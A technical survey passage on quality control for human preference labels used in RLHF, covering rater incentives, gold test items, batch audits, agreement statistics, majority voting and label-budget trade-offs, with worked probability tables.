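A rater paid per item who spends 30 seconds on a pair instead of three minutes earns six times as much per hour, and a single label doesn't show how carefully it was chosen. The Safe RLHF team paid by the hour, at an estimated 7 to 9 US dollars, about twice the local average or more. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but raters still earn the same if they stop concentrating.

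*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater's care with one number, η (eta), the share of pairs the rater judges carefully. The rater picks at random on the rest, which is equivalent to flipping labels at random at rate ε = (1 − η)/2. A rater who is careful on 80% of pairs has a flip rate of 10%.

An employer can estimate η by having an expert label some of the same pairs. Let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers response A, and p_e the probability that the expert does. The rater and the expert then agree with probability

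1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(p_e − 1/2).

If p and p_e are close to one half, this hardly depends on η, and a careful rater looks much like a careless one.

Alternatively, the employer can show the same pair to the same rater twice, without the rater knowing, and count how often the two labels match. Liu and colleagues put the probability of a match at 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ accounts for careful raters sometimes labeling the same pair differently. The table compares the two checks. The last column shows roughly how many checked pairs are needed to tell the two raters apart with a 5% risk of error each way.

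| Check | Agreement, always careful | Agreement, careful on 80% | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's label, clear pairs (p = p_e = 0.95) | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Expert's label, close pairs (p = p_e = 0.7) | 58.0% | 56.4% | 10,000 |
| Rater's own second label (δ = 0.1) | 95.0% | 86.0% | 110 |

Using estimated preference probabilities for four real datasets, Liu and colleagues calculate that even the best possible test would require an expert to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of them. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that much checking could have them do the labelling instead. Checking would be harder still with a very large workforce, because each rater may label too few pairs. In NVIDIA's 2025 dataset, three to five people labelled each of 40,476 pairs, an average of only 20 to 30 labels per rater.

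Repeated pairs cost less than expert checks, but careless raters can pass them more easily. For example, a rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent. Careful raters may also change their minds on near-ties, so δ probably rises on the same pairs where expert checks work badly.

The employer can tie pay to either check. A bonus contract pays a fixed extra sum to raters who pass a threshold, and a linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu and colleagues compare each with an ideal in which the employer can see η directly. With n checked pairs, the employer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus contract and 1/n under the best linear one. Quadrupling the number of checks would therefore cut the loss to about a quarter with the linear contract, but only to a little under half with the bonus. A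 bonus mainly motivates raters near the threshold, because those well above it gain little from extra care. These results come from a model in which raters weigh pay against effort, and real raters may respond differently.

### Raters who use chatbots

A rater can also save effort by pasting the pair into a chatbot and copying its answer. NVIDIA's guidelines allow web searches to check facts but forbid copying AI-generated text, and Wang and colleagues report that both vendors took steps to stop raters from using language models. These rules show that employers worry about the problem, but not how many raters do it.

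The usual checks are poorly suited to catching raters who have a chatbot do the work. Attention checks, such as an instruction hidden in the text or a question with an obvious answer, catch people who don't read, but a chatbot processes all the text it receives. Written reasons are weaker evidence of effort than they used to be, because a chatbot can write them. Repeated pairs may not expose chatbot use either, because a chatbot would often choose the same response both times.

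Comparing a rater's test answers with researchers' labels may not catch raters who use a language model to answer. In a check by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini matched human safety labels 93% of the time, which would clear the 90% bar that the Safe RLHF team set for people if the model did as well on the test items. Supervised tests, or a conversation about why the rater chose a response, would be harder to pass with a model's help, but they cost more and don't show how the rater works afterwards.

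If raters secretly use a chatbot that labels as accurately as they do, the main damage is that their errors are no longer independent. Suppose that people and the chatbot each mislabel 20% of pairs, independently. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs. If half the raters use the same chatbot, and it always gives the same answer for a given pair, average agreement rises to 76%. The formula for converting agreement into a flip rate would then give 14% instead of 20%, although the labels are no more accurate. The chatbot may also favour its own style. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

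### Do entry tests select for the researchers' opinions?

Screening for agreement with researchers could select raters who share the researchers' opinions. The labels would then look consistent but reflect a narrow set of values. When the Safe RLHF team later checked finished batches, it did not require full agreement, partly because that might add the research team's own biases.

InstructGPT provides some evidence that screening does not strongly favour like-minded raters. OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, to test whether the model also pleased people who had not labelled its training data. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. If screening had mainly selected like-minded people, the screened group should have agreed more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*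 reports that the two groups also ranked the models similarly.

This is not conclusive, because the unscreened raters may have had easier comparisons, and people from the same vendors may share opinions whether or not they take a test. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. A better experiment would give the same pairs to admitted and rejected candidates, then check whether the two groups' labels differ more on contested moral questions than on clear breaches of the rules.

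Another response is to screen raters less. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic used loose criteria and no formal screening for its 2022 dialogue data, partly because it hoped to get more varied data. Its crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, but the disagreements may therefore include some legitimate differences as well as errors. Even with looser screening, the developer would still influence the labels, because guidelines and onboarding also shape what raters choose, as Chalkidis argues.

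Whether a screening test narrows the range of opinions among raters depends largely on its items. A candidate who marks working instructions for theft as safe has misread the policy, and rejecting that person need not narrow the range. But a candidate who disagrees with the researchers about a political joke may have understood the policy, and rejecting people for such disagreements can exclude their opinions. A developer can limit this problem by scoring candidates only on items that the written rules clearly decide, and by recording their answers to contested items without using them to pass or fail anyone.

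## Test items with known answers and batch audits

A rater who passed an entry test may later become bored or rushed. Developers can keep measuring raters by mixing gold items, which are pairs whose answer the developer already knows, in with ordinary pairs. They can also audit each finished batch by having someone they trust more check a sample of it.

### Writing, hiding and retiring gold items

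The simplest way to get a gold item is to pick a clear case and label it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a dataset of offensive tweets with five quality questions in every batch of 40. One was an instruction to give a particular answer, two were repeats, and two were tweets the researchers had already labelled as inoffensive or highly offensive. The researchers dropped every batch with two or more wrong answers, which removed 12% of the data.

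Researchers can also make test items by deliberately writing a bad response, as in *Play Favorites* (2025), or by reusing items that earlier raters agreed on. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took some of its test items from posts that raters from every country had given the same label, and updated them during the study. Replacing items regularly makes them harder to memorise. A developer should also retire an item if otherwise accurate raters keep getting it wrong, because its gold answer is probably mistaken or debatable.

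Very easy test items detect only people who aren't reading. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 participants answered simple factual and instruction-following questions unrelated to the main task. Only four people failed one of the three checks and were excluded. Most participants may have been careful, since they came from a pre-qualified pool, but passing such checks doesn't show how well someone judges the real material.

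If one response explains how to install spyware on a partner's phone and the other declines, a rater who reads only the first line of each will get the pair right. In a harder gold item, both responses open with a refusal, but one describes a method in its third paragraph. A rater who skims might get 98% of the first kind right and 70% of the second, and so would look excellent on a test made only of the first kind.

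The right answers also need to vary. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated how harmful generated images were, and the expected answer to the check items was "not at all harmful". Anyone who always gave that answer would have passed, so the researchers separately flagged raters who chose it more than 35 times. The same problem would arise in preference data if the refusal were the right choice in every gold pair. Some gold pairs should therefore contain a harmless question and a needless refusal.

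Projects differ in how strictly they treat failed checks. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), 10% of items were trivial checks, and the researchers discarded all ratings from any worker who failed. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three checks in each bundle of 30 posts and excluded a participant's labels only after two failures. If a careful rater gets each check right 97% of the time, requiring four correct out of four, as the hate-speech study did, excludes 11% of careful raters, while allowing one miss in three excludes about 0.3%.

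### What a score on gold items shows

Suppose a rater sees 20 gold items, must get at least 16 right, and has the same chance p of being right on each. The probability of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) p^k (1 − p)^(20 − k), summed over k = 16 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the rater gets right. The table gives this probability for 20 items and for other test lengths, with the pass mark always at 80%.

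| Gold items (pass mark) | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% | Right 70% | Clicks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (8) | 93% | 68% | 38% | 5% |
| 20 (16) | 96% | 63% | 24% | 0.6% |
| 40 (32) | 98% | 59% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 100 (80) | 99.9% | 56% | 1.6% | practically zero |

Twenty items are enough to catch raters who click at random, but about a quarter of raters who are wrong 30% of the time will still pass. Raising the pass mark to 17 would cut that share to 11%, but it would also fail 13% of the good raters instead of 4%. Adding more items reduces both kinds of error, except for raters whose accuracy is close to the pass mark.

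When most raters are good, failing the test is also weaker evidence of a bad rater than it seems. If 90% of raters are right 90% of the time and the rest are right 70% of the time, about a third of those who fail the 20-item test are good raters, so it makes sense to review someone's work before discarding it. *Whose View of Safety?* included such a review, and a thoughtful comment on a failed check could be reason to keep a rater's data.

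Gold items cost money because they produce no new labels. At three minutes per pair, 20 items take an hour of each rater's time and 100 take five hours. If one item in ten is gold, a rater labels 180 ordinary pairs before completing a 20-item test, and the developer may have to discard those labels. Gold items add proportionally more cost when many raters each label a few pairs. Raters for NVIDIA's 2025 preference dataset averaged 20 to 30 labels each, so 20 gold items per person would have nearly doubled the labelling.

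### Choosing gold items with a reward model

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study how to choose gold items for preference data and what happens when pay depends on them. Most of the team also worked on *How Humans Help LLMs*, and they reuse its model of a rater who judges a share η of pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. They add a second version, in which low commitment (a small η) blurs the rater's judgement on every pair. The probability of preferring A to B then becomes

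σ(η (r(x, A) − r(x, B))),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula when η = 1 and a coin toss when η = 0.

The two versions have different implications for easy items. The table compares a fully committed rater with one whose η is 0.5.

| Fully committed rater is right | Half-committed, random on half the pairs | Half-committed, blurred on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 95% | 73% | 81% |
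| 99.99% | 75% | 99% |

Raters with low commitment probably do some random clicking and some shallow reading. The clearest items are the best test for random clicking but are nearly useless for detecting shallow reading. For that, a developer would do better with items that a careful rater gets right about 95% of the time.

In the model, the employer pays a bonus if the estimate of η from the gold items is high enough. For a rater with fixed habits, the risk of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially as the number of gold items grows. But a rater who knows the rule can respond to a more precise test by letting their accuracy slip closer to the pass mark. With 100 items and a pass mark of 80, a rater whose accuracy drops from 90% to 85% still passes 93% of the time. The employer's loss under a bonus contract therefore shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of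 gold items. *How Humans Help LLMs* found this rate for one kind of check, and Liu and colleagues extend the result to a broad class of statistical tests.

They conclude from this that gold items should have certain answers and look like the ordinary ones. To find such items cheaply, they run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs. They score each pair's certainty as 2|p̂ − 1/2|, where p̂ is the model's estimated probability that A is better, and keep the highest-scoring pairs, which experts can then check. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by certainty.

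They then ran an experiment on the survey platform Prolific. Ninety people each chose the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, two of which were gold, and earned a bonus if they got both gold items right. Half saw ordinary-looking gold items picked by the reward model. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence stating which response to select.

| Type of gold item | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed | Gap |
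|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary-looking items separate good raters from poor ones better than the instructed items do. This is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Even if each half had split evenly between passes and failures, the 4-point difference between the gaps would have a standard error of about 5 points. In one instructed item, the added sentence pointed to the harmful response, so a rater who kept to the main task and chose the safer response would have failed. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well either type of item predicts accuracy on difficult pairs.

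### Auditing whole batches

For Safe RLHF, the labelling firm's quality team first reviewed each batch of finished work. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of the batch and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. Two researchers had to approve a rejection. According to *Safe RLHF*, the researchers did not require full agreement partly because the firm could not realistically or affordably deliver it.

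Suppose the researchers would agree with 85% of the labels in a batch of 1,000, and they check 100 of them. The batch passes if they find no more than 10 disagreements. If the checks are treated as independent draws, the probability of passing is 9.9%. The exact probability is 8.8%, because the researchers never check the same pair twice, so each disagreement they find leaves fewer in the rest of the batch. The next table uses the simpler calculation.

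| True agreement in the batch | Chance of passing a 100-pair audit |
|---|---|
| 95% | 99% |
| 92% | 82% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 85% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.6% |

A batch that exactly meets the 90% standard fails about four times in ten. Doubling the audit to 200 pairs lowers the 85% batch's chance of passing to 2.5% but hardly changes the 90% batch's chance.

Checking 10% of each batch can mislead, because an audit's reliability depends mostly on the number of pairs checked, and much less on their share of the batch. In a batch of 200 pairs, 10% is only 20, and a batch with 85% agreement would pass about 40% of the time. Developers who work in small batches should set a minimum number of checks as well as a percentage.

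Factories have long used this kind of test, known as acceptance sampling. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) adapted it to labelled data in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. The developer chooses an error rate low enough to count as good and another high enough to count as bad, then sets the acceptable risk of rejecting a good batch (the producer's risk) and of accepting a bad one (the consumer's risk). These four numbers determine how many items to check and how many errors to allow. For example, checking 100 pairs and allowing up to 10 disagreements gives a producer's risk of about 1% if 5% disagreement counts as good, and a consumer's risk of about 10% if 15% counts as bad.

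Acceptance sampling only determines whether a batch passes or fails. Measuring the error rate takes more checks. Klie and colleagues put the margin of error at about ±5.5 percentage points for 100 checks on a batch of 1,000 with a true error rate of 10%.

An auditor can save work by checking items one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two older text datasets with known errors, counting a 1% error rate as good and 3% as bad. In the first dataset, 6.4% of sentences had errors, and sequential checking needed 92 items on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. In the second, the error rate was 2%, between the two limits, and sequential checking saved less, needing 462 items instead of 682. Such strict limits make little sense for preference pairs, because even researchers often disagree on them.

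Even the 90% in *Safe RLHF* looks high for safety rankings. Its raters' agreement implies a flip rate of about 21%, and at that rate a typical batch of rankings would pass a 100-pair audit less than 1% of the time. Like the entry test, the audit may have covered an easier task. The researchers may also have seen each label before judging it, and it is easier to accept a defensible label than to arrive at the same one unprompted. An audit is more informative if the checker labels each pair before seeing the rater's choice.

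### Errors that both checks miss

Gold answers can be wrong. If 2 of the 20 are wrong, a rater who is right 90% of the time passes with a probability of 77% instead of 96%. The wrong answers don't lower the score of a rater who makes the same mistakes as whoever wrote them, so the test favours such raters. Reward models can introduce these errors systematically, for example by being very certain that a longer answer is better.

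The gold answer can also depend on who wrote it. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with domain experts on the same preference items. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of items in one dataset and 8.5% in another. Audits have the same problem, because the researchers' own labels serve as the gold answers. Developers can reduce the problem by using only items on which crowdworkers and experts agree.

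Raters may also learn to recognise gold items. Liu and colleagues cite 2018 work by Checco, Bates and Demartini on how raters can collude to defeat gold items. Suppose each rater sees the same 20 gold items and a separate random draw of 180 ordinary pairs from 10,000. Three raters who compared lists would share all 20 gold items and almost no ordinary pairs, so they could be careful on the gold items and click through the rest. If each rater's 20 gold items came from a pool of 500, they would learn very little by comparing lists. A batch audit avoids this weakness if the researchers draw the sample after the raters have finished.

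Both checks can miss errors concentrated in one subject or one rater. Suppose 2% of the pairs concern one dangerous subject. A random set of 20 gold items has a 67% chance of including none of them. If every label on that subject is wrong and 95% of the others are right, the batch still passes a 100-pair audit 92% of the time. Someone who mislabels pairs deliberately could aim for this pattern. Sampling each sensitive subject separately is the remedy. Sampling each rater separately also helps, because one careless person among ten good ones barely changes the batch average.

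### Estimating quality without gold answers

Some preference labels have no right answer to test against. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for example, collected labels from more than 3,600 people in five countries who were instructed to rely solely on their own opinions. A company also can't slip in test items when chatbot users pick between two responses to their own question, because it doesn't choose the question.

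Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. Let μ (mu) be the probability that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model's response, averaged over prompts. A user with attentiveness η then chooses the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a random clicker in about 25. Classifying users as attentive if they pick the stronger model at least 31 times would misclassify about 2% of fully attentive users and 6% of random clickers.

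Most users fall somewhere in between, so Cai and Li use expectation maximisation to estimate how attentiveness varies among users. The method starts with a guess at this distribution and combines it with each user's choices to work out how attentive that user probably is. It then revises the guess to fit those results and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The developer cannot separate μ from η using the choices alone, because someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6 or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. The developer therefore needs an outside estimate of μ, which Cai and Li suggest getting from experts' labels on a few tens of pairs.

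They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, dropped the least attentive fifth, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the remaining users' labels. The table shows how often a response from the trained model beat one from the original model. The last column uses the users' true attentiveness, which a real company would not know.

| μ for the two models | All users | After filtering | Filtering by true attentiveness |
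|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the two models are equally good, careful and careless users look the same, so the filter doesn't help. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the method assumes, with a fixed level of attention on every prompt, so results with real people could be worse.

The method carries a further risk for safety labels because it treats a preference for the stronger model as a sign of attention. If that model also answers dangerous requests more readily, users who want such answers will look especially attentive, and the filter will keep their labels.

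## Repeated labels, agreement measures and agreement filtering

Unlike gold items and audits, repeated labelling does not depend on someone who already knows the right answer. The developer gives the same pair to several raters, compares their choices to see how reliable the labels are, and combines them into one label that is wrong less often. But each extra label on a pair costs about as much as a first label on a new pair.

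### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can be high simply because one answer is very common. Suppose two raters mark the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe.

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: safe | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of responses. But if each had picked six responses at random and called them unsafe, they would still agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.72% on average. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

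κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave each answer as often as they actually did but assigned their answers to items at random. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and chance-level agreement gives κ = 0. For this table, κ = (0.9000 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11.

A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless. Two raters who are each right 95% of the time would produce almost exactly this table if only one response in 100 was unsafe. Only about one in six responses that a rater marked as unsafe would then really be unsafe, and the rest would be false alarms.

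Krippendorff's alpha (α) compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the observed disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the expected disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The pool here has 200 labels, 12 of them "unsafe", so D_e = 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199) = 0.113 and α = 1 − 0.100/0.113 = 0.12. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if each rater labels only some of the items. The basic kappa compares two raters, and a variant, Fleiss's kappa, handles more.

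For preference pairs, chance agreement is usually close to 50%, because developers can shuffle which response appears first. Kappa is then 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. If raters err independently at the same rate ε, kappa equals (1 − 2ε)². InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Correcting for chance adds little for shuffled pairs because it only rescales the agreement rate, but it matters a great deal when raters label single responses as safe or unsafe and most responses are safe.

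Both measures can weight disagreements by size. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset with ratings from 0 to 4, uses quadratic weights, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), raters who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 82% of the time, but their weighted kappa was only 0.69. Fleiss's kappa between raters was 0.54 with all the rating scales pooled, which according to the paper gives a higher figure than calculating kappa for each scale and averaging the results. A developer who cares about harm would therefore do better to calculate kappa for the harm scale alone.

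### Majority votes and unanimous votes

Suppose three raters each mislabel a pair with probability ε, independently of each other. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

P(majority wrong) = 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³.

If three raters each err independently with probability ε = 0.2, their majority vote is wrong on 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4% of pairs. A developer can also filter by agreement, keeping only the pairs on which enough raters choose the same response. Requiring all three to agree keeps 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of pairs, and the raters are wrong on 0.008/0.52 = 1.5% of those.

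| Rule, with 20% error per rater | Pairs kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 100% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 10.4% |
| Majority of five | 100% | 5.8% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 5.9% |
| Three raters agree | 52% | 1.5% |
| At least four of five agree | 74% | 0.9% |
| Five raters agree | 33% | 0.1% |

Requiring unanimity often discards more pairs than necessary. Requiring four votes out of five keeps more pairs than requiring three out of three, with fewer errors, although it takes two more labels per pair. A developer who wants only a majority of three can ask the third rater only when the first two disagree, which gives the same result with an average of 2.32 labels per pair.

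Voting helps least on hard pairs. If each rater errs 40% of the time, the majority of three is still wrong 35% of the time. If each rater errs 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than a single rater.

### When raters share mistakes

The arithmetic changes a great deal if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose every rater gets the same 10% of pairs wrong and errs independently on about 11% of the rest, so each rater's overall error rate is still 20%.

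| | All errors independent | Same mistake on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 82% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Majority of five is wrong | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Pairs on which three agree | 52% | 73% |
| Wrong labels among those pairs | 1.5% | 13.8% |

Even with unlimited raters, 10% of the majority labels would be wrong. Filtering for unanimity is slightly worse than taking the majority here, because it keeps every shared mistake and discards many pairs that the majority labeled correctly.

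Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, describe the extreme case, in which all raters are right on some items and all are wrong on the rest, so voting is no more accurate than a single label. They also prove that if raters are more often right than wrong on every item, a majority vote works best, for a given average accuracy, when all items are equally difficult.

Uneven difficulty also weakens the filter. In a dataset where half the pairs are easy, with a 2% rater error rate, and half are hard, with a 40% rate, three raters agree on 94% of the easy pairs but only 28% of the hard ones. Filtering therefore reduces hard pairs from half of the data to 23%. About 5% of the surviving labels are wrong, compared with 2% if every pair had the average error rate of 21%. Almost all the errors are on the hard pairs, where 23% of the unanimous labels are wrong. The filter also discards some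 pairs on which raters legitimately disagree.

### Published agreement filters

For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most. It also removed the work of raters who seemed untrustworthy or often disagreed with others. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706.

Some of that rise would have occurred even if the retained ratings were no better than the discarded ones. If five raters each chose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping the three that agree most would produce 100% agreement. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it still inflates the second kappa. The two figures measure how much more consistent the retained ratings are, but not how many errors the filter removed.

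Wang and colleagues used a similar filter for NVIDIA's 2025 preference data. They dropped any pair that a rater marked as having no valid response. Each remaining pair had three to five labels, and they kept the three closest in strength of preference. If those three differed by more than two steps, they dropped the pair.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences in this dataset are more reliable. It withheld one rater's label and looked at pairs where the other raters all favoured the same response. The withheld rater agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often when their preference was strong than when it was weak (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 4.32 points). At medium and high strength, agreement was 100%.

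The filter probably explains that perfect score. If one rater prefers response A by two steps and another prefers response B by one, their ratings are three steps apart and the filter removes the pair. A check on the filtered data therefore can't find strong disagreements about direction. A fairer check would withhold one rater's label before filtering. The paper does warn against a more obvious circularity, comparing the combined label with the ratings that produced it, which gives 100% agreement at every strength above a tie.

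Agreement filters can also discard useful pairs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited labelling budget was better spent on pairs whose two responses received almost equal scores from a reward model. Raters disagree most on such pairs, so an agreement filter tends to drop them. But the experiments used a simulated labeller and did not account for some pairs being harder to label than others, so the results may overstate how useful real raters' labels on such pairs are.

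### Estimating accuracy and labels together

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that estimates each rater's accuracy from the labels and gives more weight to accurate raters. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) reports that many researchers still treat it as the baseline for combining crowdworkers' labels.

The Dawid–Skene method estimates raters' accuracies and the correct labels together, because working out either requires the other. It starts with a guess and alternates between the two using expectation maximisation, which Cai and Li also applied to chatbot users. Unlike their method, it needs several raters per pair.

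The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives each rater two accuracies, one for each possible right answer. This suits safety labels, because a rater may be good at recognising safe responses but poor at spotting unsafe ones. When the order of responses is random, one accuracy per rater is enough. The following example uses one accuracy for each of three raters who labelled the same ten pairs.

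| Votes | Number of pairs | Chance that the majority is right, after one round |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 3 | 98% |
| Rater 3 disagrees with the others | 3 | 90% |
| Rater 2 disagrees with the others | 3 | 90% |
| Rater 1 disagrees with the others | 1 | 38% |

1. Start by assuming that the majority is right on all ten pairs. *SkillAggregation* starts from random accuracies instead, but the steps that follow are the same.
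2. Estimate each rater's accuracy. Rater 1 is with the majority on nine pairs, so the estimate is 90%. Raters 2 and 3 are each with it on seven, so theirs is 70%.
3. Convert the accuracies to odds. Rater 1's odds of being right are 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the others' are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33.
4. Work out new labels. For each pair, multiply the odds of the raters who chose a response and divide by the odds of those who chose the other. When rater 1 disagrees with the others, the odds that the majority is right are 2.33 × 2.33 / 9 = 0.60, which is a probability of 38%. The label therefore switches to rater 1's choice.
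5. Estimate the accuracies again, counting each label by its probability. Rater 1 stays at about 90%, and the other two fall to 63%.

The method repeats steps 3 to 5 until the estimates stop changing much. Here, further rounds slowly move the estimate for rater 1 towards 100% and those for the others towards 60%, until rater 1 decides every pair. Ten pairs are far too few to justify that much confidence in one rater.

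With enough data, the method beats majority voting when raters differ widely in accuracy. If one rater is right 95% of the time and two are right 65% of the time, a majority vote is wrong on 14.5% of pairs. The best weighting uses only the first rater's label and is wrong on 5%. If all three are equally accurate, the best weighting is the majority vote, so the method has no advantage. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that, on images with artificial label errors, expectation maximisation often left fewer wrong labels than majority voting but took much longer to run.

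Preference datasets may not have enough labels per rater to estimate each rater's accuracy precisely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports averages of 225 labels per rater for MultiPref and 75 for HelpSteer2. In NVIDIA's 2025 data, the average was 20 to 30. Even if the developer knew every right answer, an estimate of 80% accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 points with 225 labels, 5 points with 75 and 8 points with 25. Without the right answers, the estimates would be less certain.

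Shared mistakes do more damage here than in a majority vote. If two raters always pick the longer response and a third reads carefully, the first two will agree on every pair. The method will then estimate that both are perfectly accurate and lower its estimate of the third rater's accuracy with each disagreement. Two raters who secretly use the same chatbot would have the same effect. Including some gold items helps because they measure accuracy independently of the other raters' choices.

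### More pairs or more labels per pair?

A developer with money for 30,000 labels could label 30,000 pairs once or 10,000 pairs three times. The table compares such choices for raters who err at random 20% of the time, again measuring a label's information by (1 − 2ε)².

| Use of labels | Labels per pair | Information per pair | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
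| Third label only if the first two differ | 2.32 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Two labels, keep pairs on which they agree | 2 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Three labels, keep unanimous pairs | 3 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Majority of five | 5 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

Labelling more pairs once gives the most information per label, and this doesn't depend on the 20% figure. Dorner and Hardt show that majority voting with m labels can give more information per label only if it multiplies 1 − 2ε by more than √m. With three labels, the multiplier is 1 + 2ε(1 − ε), which never exceeds 1.5 and so is always below √3, about 1.73.

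Their main theorem concerns a different task, choosing the more accurate of two trained classifiers. With a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many items gives the best chance of choosing correctly. An exact calculation for nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller budgets. The result can hold even when raters' errors are related to the classifiers' errors, but it can fail if wrong labels systematically favour the worse classifier.

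For training, the evidence is more mixed. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which repeated labels were better for some decision-tree models when labels were very noisy. They also cite *Clean or Annotate* (2021) for the opposite result when fine-tuning language models with realistic error rates. As a compromise, that paper recommends labelling everything once, then spending some of the budget on relabelling the examples most likely to be wrong. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes another compromise, in which a developer adds labels to an item until confidence in the combined label passes a threshold or the item reaches a maximum number of labels.

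A developer with several labels per pair can train on all of them instead of reducing them to one. If the vote is two to one, the pair can enter the training data three times, twice with the majority's preferred response as chosen and once with the other. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) finds that training on all the separate labels gives more accurate and better-calibrated models than training on majority votes, provided that the model fits the data well. Majority votes are more robust when it doesn't.

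The table also leaves out the cost of producing each pair. If writing the prompt and generating the responses costs more than about 1.7 times as much as one label, taking the majority of three labels per pair gives more information for the money than collecting one. Generating model responses is cheap, but having experts write prompts to provoke harmful answers may not be.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends putting more effort into each comparison when human labels are scarce. In its setting, the rater picks the best of N responses instead of comparing two. The paper says this takes at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which needs N − 1 comparisons. Picking the best of eight therefore takes seven comparisons, not three, so the recommendation underestimates the extra effort.

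The information formula is also less reliable at large budgets. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) fine-tuned language models on five two-choice tasks, with weak labels priced at $0.10 and good ones at $1. Buying only weak labels was best up to a budget of $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels was best above that. By the formula, ten labels that are each right 70% of the time carry 1.6 times as much information as one perfect label, whatever the budget. But the formula holds only if errors are random and more examples always help. With enough examples, adding more stops improving the model, while any systematic errors in the weak labels remain.

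*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly found that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved a reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The curation used both people and models, so the result supports careful selection in general but doesn't show that labeling each pair three times would have worked.

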